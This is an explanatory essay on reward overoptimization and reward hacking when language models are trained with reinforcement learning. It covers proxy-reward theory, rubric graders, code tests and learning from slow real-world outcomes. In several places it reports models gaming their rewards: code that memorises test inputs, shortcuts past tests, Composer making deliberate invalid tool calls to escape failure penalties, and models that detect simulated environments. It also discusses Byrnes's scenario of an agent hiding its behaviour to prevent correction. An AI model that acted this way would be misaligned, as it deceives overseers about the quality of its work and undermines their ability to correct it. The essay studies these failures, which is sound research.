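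### How the score and the quality come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways a score can diverge from true quality under optimization. The mildest is random error. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed, and the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 2 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 1.6 points better than average, and the other 0.4 points are error. This kind of error makes the improvement smaller than it looks, but average quality still rises with the score.

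Quality can fall when training pushes a model's answers outside the range where the score tracked quality. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length well past the point where more words help. Length may also correlate with quality only because well-informed writers have more to say, so padding raises the score without adding information. A capable enough model might deliberately manipulate its grader, though Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do so.

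### Whether any proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of how training proceeds. They call a proxy unhackable if an increase in its expected total can never come with a decrease in the expected total of the true reward. Writing J for a policy's expected total, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

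J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ would then look like progress while making things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, this proxy is unhackable, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

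The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so can't guide training. The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the policies to those that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

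Finite sets of policies are an exception, since they usually allow a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. This helps little with language models, because training can adjust the probability of each answer by tiny amounts.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, because their definition counts every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move between them. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Yet a policy that solved it and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable.

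*Correlated Proxies* uses a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A correlated proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than a reference policy. Suppose the robot starts with a reference policy of cleaning each room half the time, for an average true reward of 1.5. A robot that maximises the proxy for the attic and bedroom earns at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable by this test. This test is more relevant to premise 3, because developers need training to improve a model overall and can accept a reward that is wrong about some comparisons.

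### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far training can go before it does harm. Having people judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then trained a policy against a small model and tracked the policy's score from the gold model, which was not used in that training.

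They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the starting one. It is 0 when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under RL followed

gain = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how fast quality first improves and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The logarithm is natural, and the formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0. The peak is where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero, so

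d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1)

The gain at that point is β × d. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, and the gain there is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79:

| d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees no reason to stop. Larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move to d = 10.3, with a gain of 3.09. A modest improvement in the grader can therefore allow much more training before the gain peaks.

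Developers can try to limit the decline by penalizing a model for drifting from its starting point, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues this had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the quality available at a given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak quality at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger models.

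These experiments used GPT-3-era models and treated the gold model as correct by definition, so they leave out the mistakes that human judges make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also describes the curve for methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

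gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K)

Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no reliable benefit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas a real reward model can generalise between similar answers. But the rule also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and it also implies steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of running RL, so the rule still needs to be tested in full training.

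### Reward hacking with rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for the same problem in a current method for training models on open-ended work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. In each field, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, for one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

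Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, compared with 92.1% in both fields for the strong grader. In medicine, the weak grader wrongly credited criteria in 10.3% of all judgements and wrongly rejected them in 6.8%. These figures need converting before they can be used in the earlier expression 1 − f − m, because f is the share of unmet criteria wrongly credited and m is the share of met criteria wrongly rejected. If the panel counted 30% of criteria as met, for example, f would be 10.3 ÷ 70, or 15%, and m would be 6.8 ÷ 30, or 23%. Then 1 − f − m would be about 0.63, and random errors at that level would only slow training down.

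Training with the weak grader went worse than that. The grader's own scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

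| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, nearly two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that every panel judge considered unmet. This share alone doesn't prove that the model was learning to exploit the grader. It could also rise because genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on, while an unreliable grader keeps changing some of its verdicts by chance.

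HealthBench provides separate evidence of harm. With the weak grader, the model's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain, while with the strong grader it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate rose by about 25 points in larger policies too, at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A small difference in the graders' accuracy before training was associated with a large difference afterwards. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, the weak grader scored about 75 out of 100 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1), and the strong grader about 80. The panel's members also scored about 80, so the panel is a useful reference but can't be treated as the truth.

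Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- Partly met criteria (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer contains only some, such as a drug without its dose.
- Unstated content (34.6%): the grader credits a point that it inferred but the answer never made.
- Loose matches (29.4%): the answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

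The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. This suggests that better graders make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The study also offers a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the training reward did not indicate when that peak occurred.

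### When the rubric itself is the problem

A perfect grader would still reward the wrong thing if the rubric left out something important. After training on medical prompts with the strong grader, panel judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall score fell by 1.02.

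The contents of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or making true claims. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention.

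Judges working without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which probably made the contrast sharper. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model, and no physicians compared the two sets of answers. The rise on HealthBench doesn't settle the matter either, because about three quarters of the weight in its rubrics also rewards answers for what they include. The study shows clearly that a rubric and a general judgement can give conflicting results, but it is less conclusive about how much worse the answers became.

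Better grading helped even here. In science, the overall score fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* tries to avoid the decline by changing the reward before the model has time to exploit it. The method depends on the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging than at writing. To measure the gap, the researchers had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with single drafts. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when the models had only two drafts to pick from, and their advantage grew with the number of drafts and the size of the model.

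A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge during training. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. The researchers add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest one gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

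Suppose there are three criteria so far, and a story beats five of the other seven on the newest, three on the first and four on the second. Its reward is

0.5 × 5/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 = 0.61

The 100-step interval came from an experiment in which each model trained on a single criterion. Each model kept improving on its criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined, a pattern similar to the one Gao and colleagues found.

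Their formula also suggests why changing the target during training might help. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, training to d = 8 against one reward model gives a gain of 1.35, while four stages of d = 2, each with a new reward model, would give 4 × 1.45 = 5.8. Gao and colleagues derived this effect by assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, but they didn't test it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* changes the criteria but keeps the same judge, so the formula is only a rough guide to it.

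With a fixed rubric, the win rate of Qwen3-4B's stories against the starting model's soon levelled off at 55–65%. With the new method, it was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This evidence is stronger than most in this field because people did the final judging.

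The researchers also tested the two parts of the method separately:

| Reward | Win rate in fiction | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each answer scored alone | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% | – |
| Criteria added in stages, each answer scored alone | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added in stages, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Most of the improvement in fiction comes from pairwise comparison, while most of the improvement on HealthBench comes from adding criteria in stages. The researchers suggest that medical criteria are easier to check one answer at a time, whereas a plot is hard to score meaningfully without another to compare it with.

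The method delays overoptimisation, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents it. The list of 13 criteria used here runs out after 1,300 steps. The annotators compared the trained model only with its starting point. In other comparisons, a larger model without this training, Qwen3-14B, still beat it 72% of the time. Someone also had to write the criteria, so the reward still depended on human judgement about what makes a story good.

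### Why cheap graders can still be good enough

Inexpensive graders aren't always easy to exploit, so these failures don't necessarily contradict *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, in which such graders captured most of the available gain in medicine, law and finance. The judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL* had only 4 billion parameters, but it remained useful for more than 1,000 steps because it had a manageable question to answer and the criteria kept changing.

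The amount of training also matters, because a cheap grader can be an excellent choice for a short run but a poor one for a long run. Of the two illustrative graders from before, the worse has β = 0.4 and the better has β = 0.3. After a short run (d = 2), the worse grader gives a gain of 1.45, which is 91% of the better grader's 1.58. After a long run (d = 8), it gives 1.35, which is only 45% of the better grader's 3.01.

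The two studies also measured different things. The study of cheap graders used stronger judges to score the trained models, but those judges still worked from rubrics. By that standard, the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also improved, even with the weak grader. The clearest loss of quality appeared when the judges scored without the rubric. Cheap graders can therefore apply a rubric well enough even if the rubric doesn't describe quality well enough.

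### Tests for code can be gamed too

Automatic tests for code look much safer than a judge, but they cover only part of what a developer wants. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, reports on RL for software tasks with and without a monitor. The monitor reviewed the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for shortcuts that got code through the tests without solving the problem in the intended way. The average results on three benchmarks were:

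| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer problems properly. In the run without the monitor, legitimate solutions became less common late in training while the pass rate stayed high. The team used the same monitor during training and to count shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed counts as a legitimate solution in these figures. To limit this error, the team regularly reviewed new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts and updated the monitor.

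The team found a similar problem in web design. Judges that looked at code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to write longer code. A judge that operated each page in a browser produced better results without the same growth in code length.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found, without doing any RL, that coding agents can write programs that pass the tests they are shown but don't fully work. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden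 test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Some of it must come from ordinary failures to make the parts of a large program work together. Other cases were clearly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Programs with either kind of failure could pass the visible tests, so RL that used those tests as its reward would have reinforced both.

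Verifiable rewards and rubrics therefore differ in how closely they match the goal. When a program checks a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem, there is almost no gap between the reward and the goal. Tests for a short function leave a small gap, tests for an operating system leave a much larger one, and a rubric for medical advice may leave a larger one still. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so graders have to improve with them. The team generalised this from experience and did not prove it, but the other experiments with long training runs mostly fit it.

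If premise 3 required a reward to withstand unlimited optimisation, it would also rule out most programming, where RL has plainly worked. The possibility of reward hacking therefore does not by itself show that RL will fail at open-ended tasks. Success depends on whether developers can notice when the score starts to diverge from the quality of the work, and correct the reward before much more training takes place. In programming, they can often write new tests and run them within minutes. For stories and medical answers, they can ask people to compare a sample of the model's work, which is more expensive but still practical during a training run.

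## Tasks whose results come late and cannot be repeated

Developers who train a model on stories or medical answers can collect thousands of attempts and have people check a sample within days. In other work, the score is trustworthy but rarely arrives. A candidate for the US Senate gets an exact result once every six years. If the aim is to win, that result is a highly valid reward for campaign advice, but it is available too rarely. DeepSeek's first RL run used about 5.3 million scored answers, far more than the number of Senate elections ever held.

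### Three conditions for practice

In a passage that Willison reposted in November 2025, Karpathy links how well AI can learn a task to how much it can "practice" it. He says practice requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt).

| Task | Resettable | Efficient | Rewardable |
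|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short story | Yes | Yes | Only with an imperfect grader |
| Order from a live shopping site | Partly: a real order uses real money and stock | No: the site blocks mass attempts | Yes |
| Election campaign | No | No | Yes |

Better graders help only with the last column. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the other two columns matter just as much. He calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that always starts in the same state. Programming is grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with a feature missing.

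Patel's test case is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. Success is easy to check, since an item was either ordered or not, yet he thought progress had been much slower than in programming. He attributes this partly to models seeing less high-quality visual data in pretraining, and to an hour of video taking up about a million tokens. But he attributes much of the difference to the difficulty of repeating tasks, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout.

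He extends the argument to building a business, winning court cases, trading for profit and running an election campaign. Each requires interacting with the real world, and the results may take months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun the year with one decision changed to see which decision worked.

### Where computer use stands

The premise that computer use lags was already out of date for short tasks when Patel's essay appeared. People score 72.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a real desktop system, according to gentic.news. In the month the essay appeared, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. By August the best agent system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

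Longer tasks remain harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced short, narrow tasks with 108 complete workflows, such as filing an expenses claim, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Each has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score counts the checkpoints reached, and the strict score counts only tasks with every checkpoint passed. Steel, which tracks published results, had these among its entries in late November 2026:

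| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark's authors |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Run by Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Run by OpenAI on the offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |

The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking, but scores have clearly risen quickly since the benchmark appeared in June. OpenAI also reports faster work, with GPT-6 Astra taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. The strict scores are low partly because small failures accumulate. A model with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would pass all of them in only 44% of tasks.

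These results fit Patel's explanation better than his description of the pace. He expected computer use to improve rapidly once developers could copy common websites and applications cheaply, and developers have been buying such copies. General improvements in the models may also account for much of the rise. The benchmark's websites are also self-hosted copies, and a language model plays the user when a task calls for information or permission, as *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes. High scores therefore show that models can learn software that developers can copy, and developers cannot copy an electorate.

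### How many attempts a small improvement takes

Suppose one strategy succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. An advantage of that size would be valuable in business or law, but luck hides it in a small number of attempts. Statisticians commonly plan a comparison so that it has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of attempts needed for each strategy is then roughly

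n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 55% against 50%, this is 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 attempts with each strategy. Larger differences need far fewer:

| Success rates | Attempts needed with each strategy |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 90% and 50% | 17 |

If a coding attempt takes ten minutes and a developer runs a thousand at once, the 3,120 attempts in the first row take 40 minutes. A founder whose attempts each take a year would need 3,120 years to make that many one after another. Launching 3,120 companies at once would take only a year, but many would compete with one another, and the best strategy might change before the results came in.

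RL adjusts a model without first testing for statistical significance, but the same noise affects it. If success counts as a pass, the earlier formula for grading errors gives a similar answer. The weaker strategy passes half the time, so f is 0.5, and the better one fails 45% of the time, so m is 0.45. Then 1 − f − m is 0.05, and training needs about 400 times as many attempts as it would with a grader that always passed the better strategy and failed the weaker one.

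GRPO also has difficulty with work that cannot be repeated, because it compares several attempts at the same problem. A court case that happens once gives a group of one, so its reward equals the group's mean and its advantage is zero. Other RL methods compare the result with a prediction of how well the attempt should have gone, but an accurate prediction requires experience of similar cases.

### Finding the decision that mattered

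Even a clear result does not show which of a model's decisions caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, it can separate good decisions from bad ones only over many attempts.

Detecting the effect of a single decision takes longer as tasks grow. Suppose a project's outcome is the sum of 100 equally important decisions, each of which goes well or badly at random. Each decision explains 1% of the variation in outcomes. By the same statistical standard as before, detecting its effect takes about 780 projects, or about 7,800 if there are 1,000 decisions. The same projects can provide evidence about every decision at once, but only if similar decisions recur from project to project.

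Developers already face this problem when training coding models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its coding model's attempts at a single task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to call a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

It is an open question how long a task can be before simple methods stop working. Lambert discussed this in 2025 in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. At the time, attempts at mathematics and coding problems used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and people were discussing tasks with 1 million to 100 million. Lambert saw some reason to expect simple methods to keep working, because researchers had once thought mathematics would need a separate reward for each step, but rewarding only the final result had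 worked better. However, he noted that longer attempts give a model more ways to raise its score without doing the work. He also suspected that products such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which compiles long reports from the web, had learned the component skills in shorter tasks rather than from scores on finished reports. Overall, he leaned slightly towards pessimism. Cursor's longer training attempts show that these methods now work on longer tasks than they did then, though in a field where developers can repeat the attempts.

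### Copied websites and simulated workplaces

The most direct solution is to build a copy of the environment that developers can reset. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes an industry of more than 35 companies that sell training environments. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds, for a total of several million dollars or more. Developers can reuse the copies for later models. Other companies imitate workplace software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, and developers can combine these imitations into a simulated office where a message changes the assignment halfway through. Lawyers, doctors and finance professionals write the tasks and specify how to score them.

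The rising computer-use scores suggest that this works for software. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that programming is easier to simulate than robotics, but that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. In many open-ended tasks, people make up most of the environment. A simulated market, for example, relies on someone's assumptions about what customers will buy. If those assumptions are wrong, the model learns to sell to customers unlike the real ones, and simulated profit becomes another proxy reward it can exploit.

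Models may also behave differently in a simulated environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Cursor's models, reports that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then try tricks that earn more reward there. Practicing such tricks would prepare a model badly for real work, however many attempts it made.

### Rewards from real measurements

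In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn in the real world instead of a simulator. They argue that an agent will find plenty of "grounded" rewards there, which are measured consequences of its actions, such as costs, error rates, sales, exam results and health data. A neural network would choose and combine measurements to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly, so a small amount of human judgement could direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

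Grounded rewards avoid one weakness of judges and rubrics, because they depend on what happened rather than on how an answer reads. They also arrive sooner than a final outcome: step counts are available every day, while better health may take years to show. But these early measurements are less valid as measures of the final outcome. Weekly sales are available sooner than five-year profit, but a manager can raise them with discounts that ruin the business. Frequent measurement also doesn't create more attempts. Weighing one person every week gives 52 results a year, but they all come from the same attempt and are all affected by illness, holidays and the weather.

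Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach its user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Developers would normally switch such an agent off and change the reward. Byrnes expects that to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding its behaviour. The user's satisfaction reports would not help if the agent could manipulate those too.

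Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents trained this way could become extremely capable. His argument is about whether people could control them, so it gives little support to premise 3 as a claim about capability. The paint shaker example is still relevant to the premise, because an agent that earns its reward that way has stopped learning about fitness.

### Learning from users at scale

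A company with enough users can collect real results quickly. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It handles 3,120 requests, the number of attempts in the comparison of two strategies, in less than a second.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

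0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The basic method requires results from the model it is currently training, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects the data for the next step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

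In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. The company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the new version made modest gains. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also exploited faults in the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

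Dwarkesh Patel objects that this kind of learning works only when millions of people want nearly the same thing. Tab learns one objective from all its users, but not how a particular company operates, because one company produces too little data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions for individual organisations. They also expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as tasks get longer, because users will judge finished work rather than single edits.

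Pooling results across users might still work for slower outcomes. A company whose model advised 10,000 small firms could in principle observe 10,000 annual profits, more than it would need to compare two strategies. But the firms would have to share their accounts and follow the advice, and they would differ in so many other ways that the comparison would need more of them. By the end of the year, the company would probably also have replaced the model that gave the advice. Year-long feedback could then improve a model a little each year, so slow progress on such tasks seems more likely than none.

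### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation takes a different approach, by getting more from each attempt. It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the task and writes an answer. The teacher is the same model with extra information, such as an error message, and it does not write anything. It assigns a probability to each token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In one version, the advantage of each token is

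advantage = log(probability with the extra information ÷ probability without it)

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.8 and "water" 0.6, and that these become 0.9 and 0.06 when the complaint is included in its context. The advantages are then log(0.9/0.8) = +0.12 and log(0.06/0.6) = −2.30. Training keeps the answer and discourages the addition, whereas GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage.

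No grader or reward model is necessary, but the extra information has to come from somewhere. The teacher in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) sees the correct solution, so that version needs an answer key. Other versions need less:

- Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show the teacher error messages and failed tests. On competitive programming, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% under GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. On very hard problems the method could learn before any attempt had succeeded, and found solutions in a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.
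- Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use expert demonstrations or new texts. A model taught about natural disasters from after its training data ended answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training on question–answer pairs. On questions that relied on the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98% against 80%.
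- Kleine Buening and colleagues use whatever the user wrote next. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 13.7 to 16.2 on a creative writing test. A smaller model improved on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts, mainly mathematics and code.
- *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The teacher sees what an action led to, so even a failed action can provide a lesson.

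Cursor used the method to correct mistakes that barely affect the final reward. It inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where Composer went wrong, and trained the model to act on that turn as it would have with the hint.

Patel wants to apply this to whole periods of work. After a week on a project, a model with the full record in its context has a lot of information about the organisation. Self-distillation could train the base model to make the same predictions without the record, so that what the model learned lasts beyond the session. In his sketch, the user gives a thumbs-up before this training happens, so a human is again grading the model, though only once a week.

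Self-distillation is the most promising of the proposals for rare events. A judge's written opinion may explain why an argument failed, which is far more useful than knowing only that it lost. But the teacher has to interpret the explanation correctly. If a company fails and the model wrongly blames pricing, self-distillation reinforces the mistake, and no outside score corrects it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model was too poor a teacher and learned less from self-distillation than from imitation. Self-distillation beat imitation by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion.

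The method can also damage a model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews its use in mathematics and identifies the main danger as collapse, a progressive narrowing of the model's range of reasoning. It cites losses of up to 17% in models already trained to reason at length. The student can also learn to rely on information it will not have when deployed. None of these experiments trained a model on the results of a business, a campaign or a trial, so the case for using the method on such tasks rests on experiments in which feedback arrived within seconds or minutes.

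### Practice in environments the model builds

Patel's most speculative suggestion is "dreaming". A model would use what it had seen of a real job to write a simulation of it, try different strategies there and update its parameters on the ones that worked. He compares this with EfficientZero, an AI system that learned Atari games. After two hours on an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice with the same practice, but it would also have simulated dozens of games internally for every real step. Many hours of simulated practice for each real hour would let a model learn more from scarce experience.

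A limited form of this is already in use. As Composer improved during training, it began to solve most of its problems, so Cursor created harder ones. In total, Cursor created 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the original tests pass. The model sometimes recovered the missing code instead of rewriting it. Once, it found a leftover cache and worked out the cache's format to read a deleted function's signature.

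Those tasks used real programs and real tests. A simulated election would be built only from the model's beliefs about voters, so rehearsing in it cannot correct those beliefs if they are wrong. EfficientZero could check its predictions against the actual game at every step, while a campaign adviser learns the result at the end. Rehearsal could still make a model better at applying what it knows, as a practice trial does for a lawyer. It would help most where the model understands the people involved but has had little practice dealing with them.

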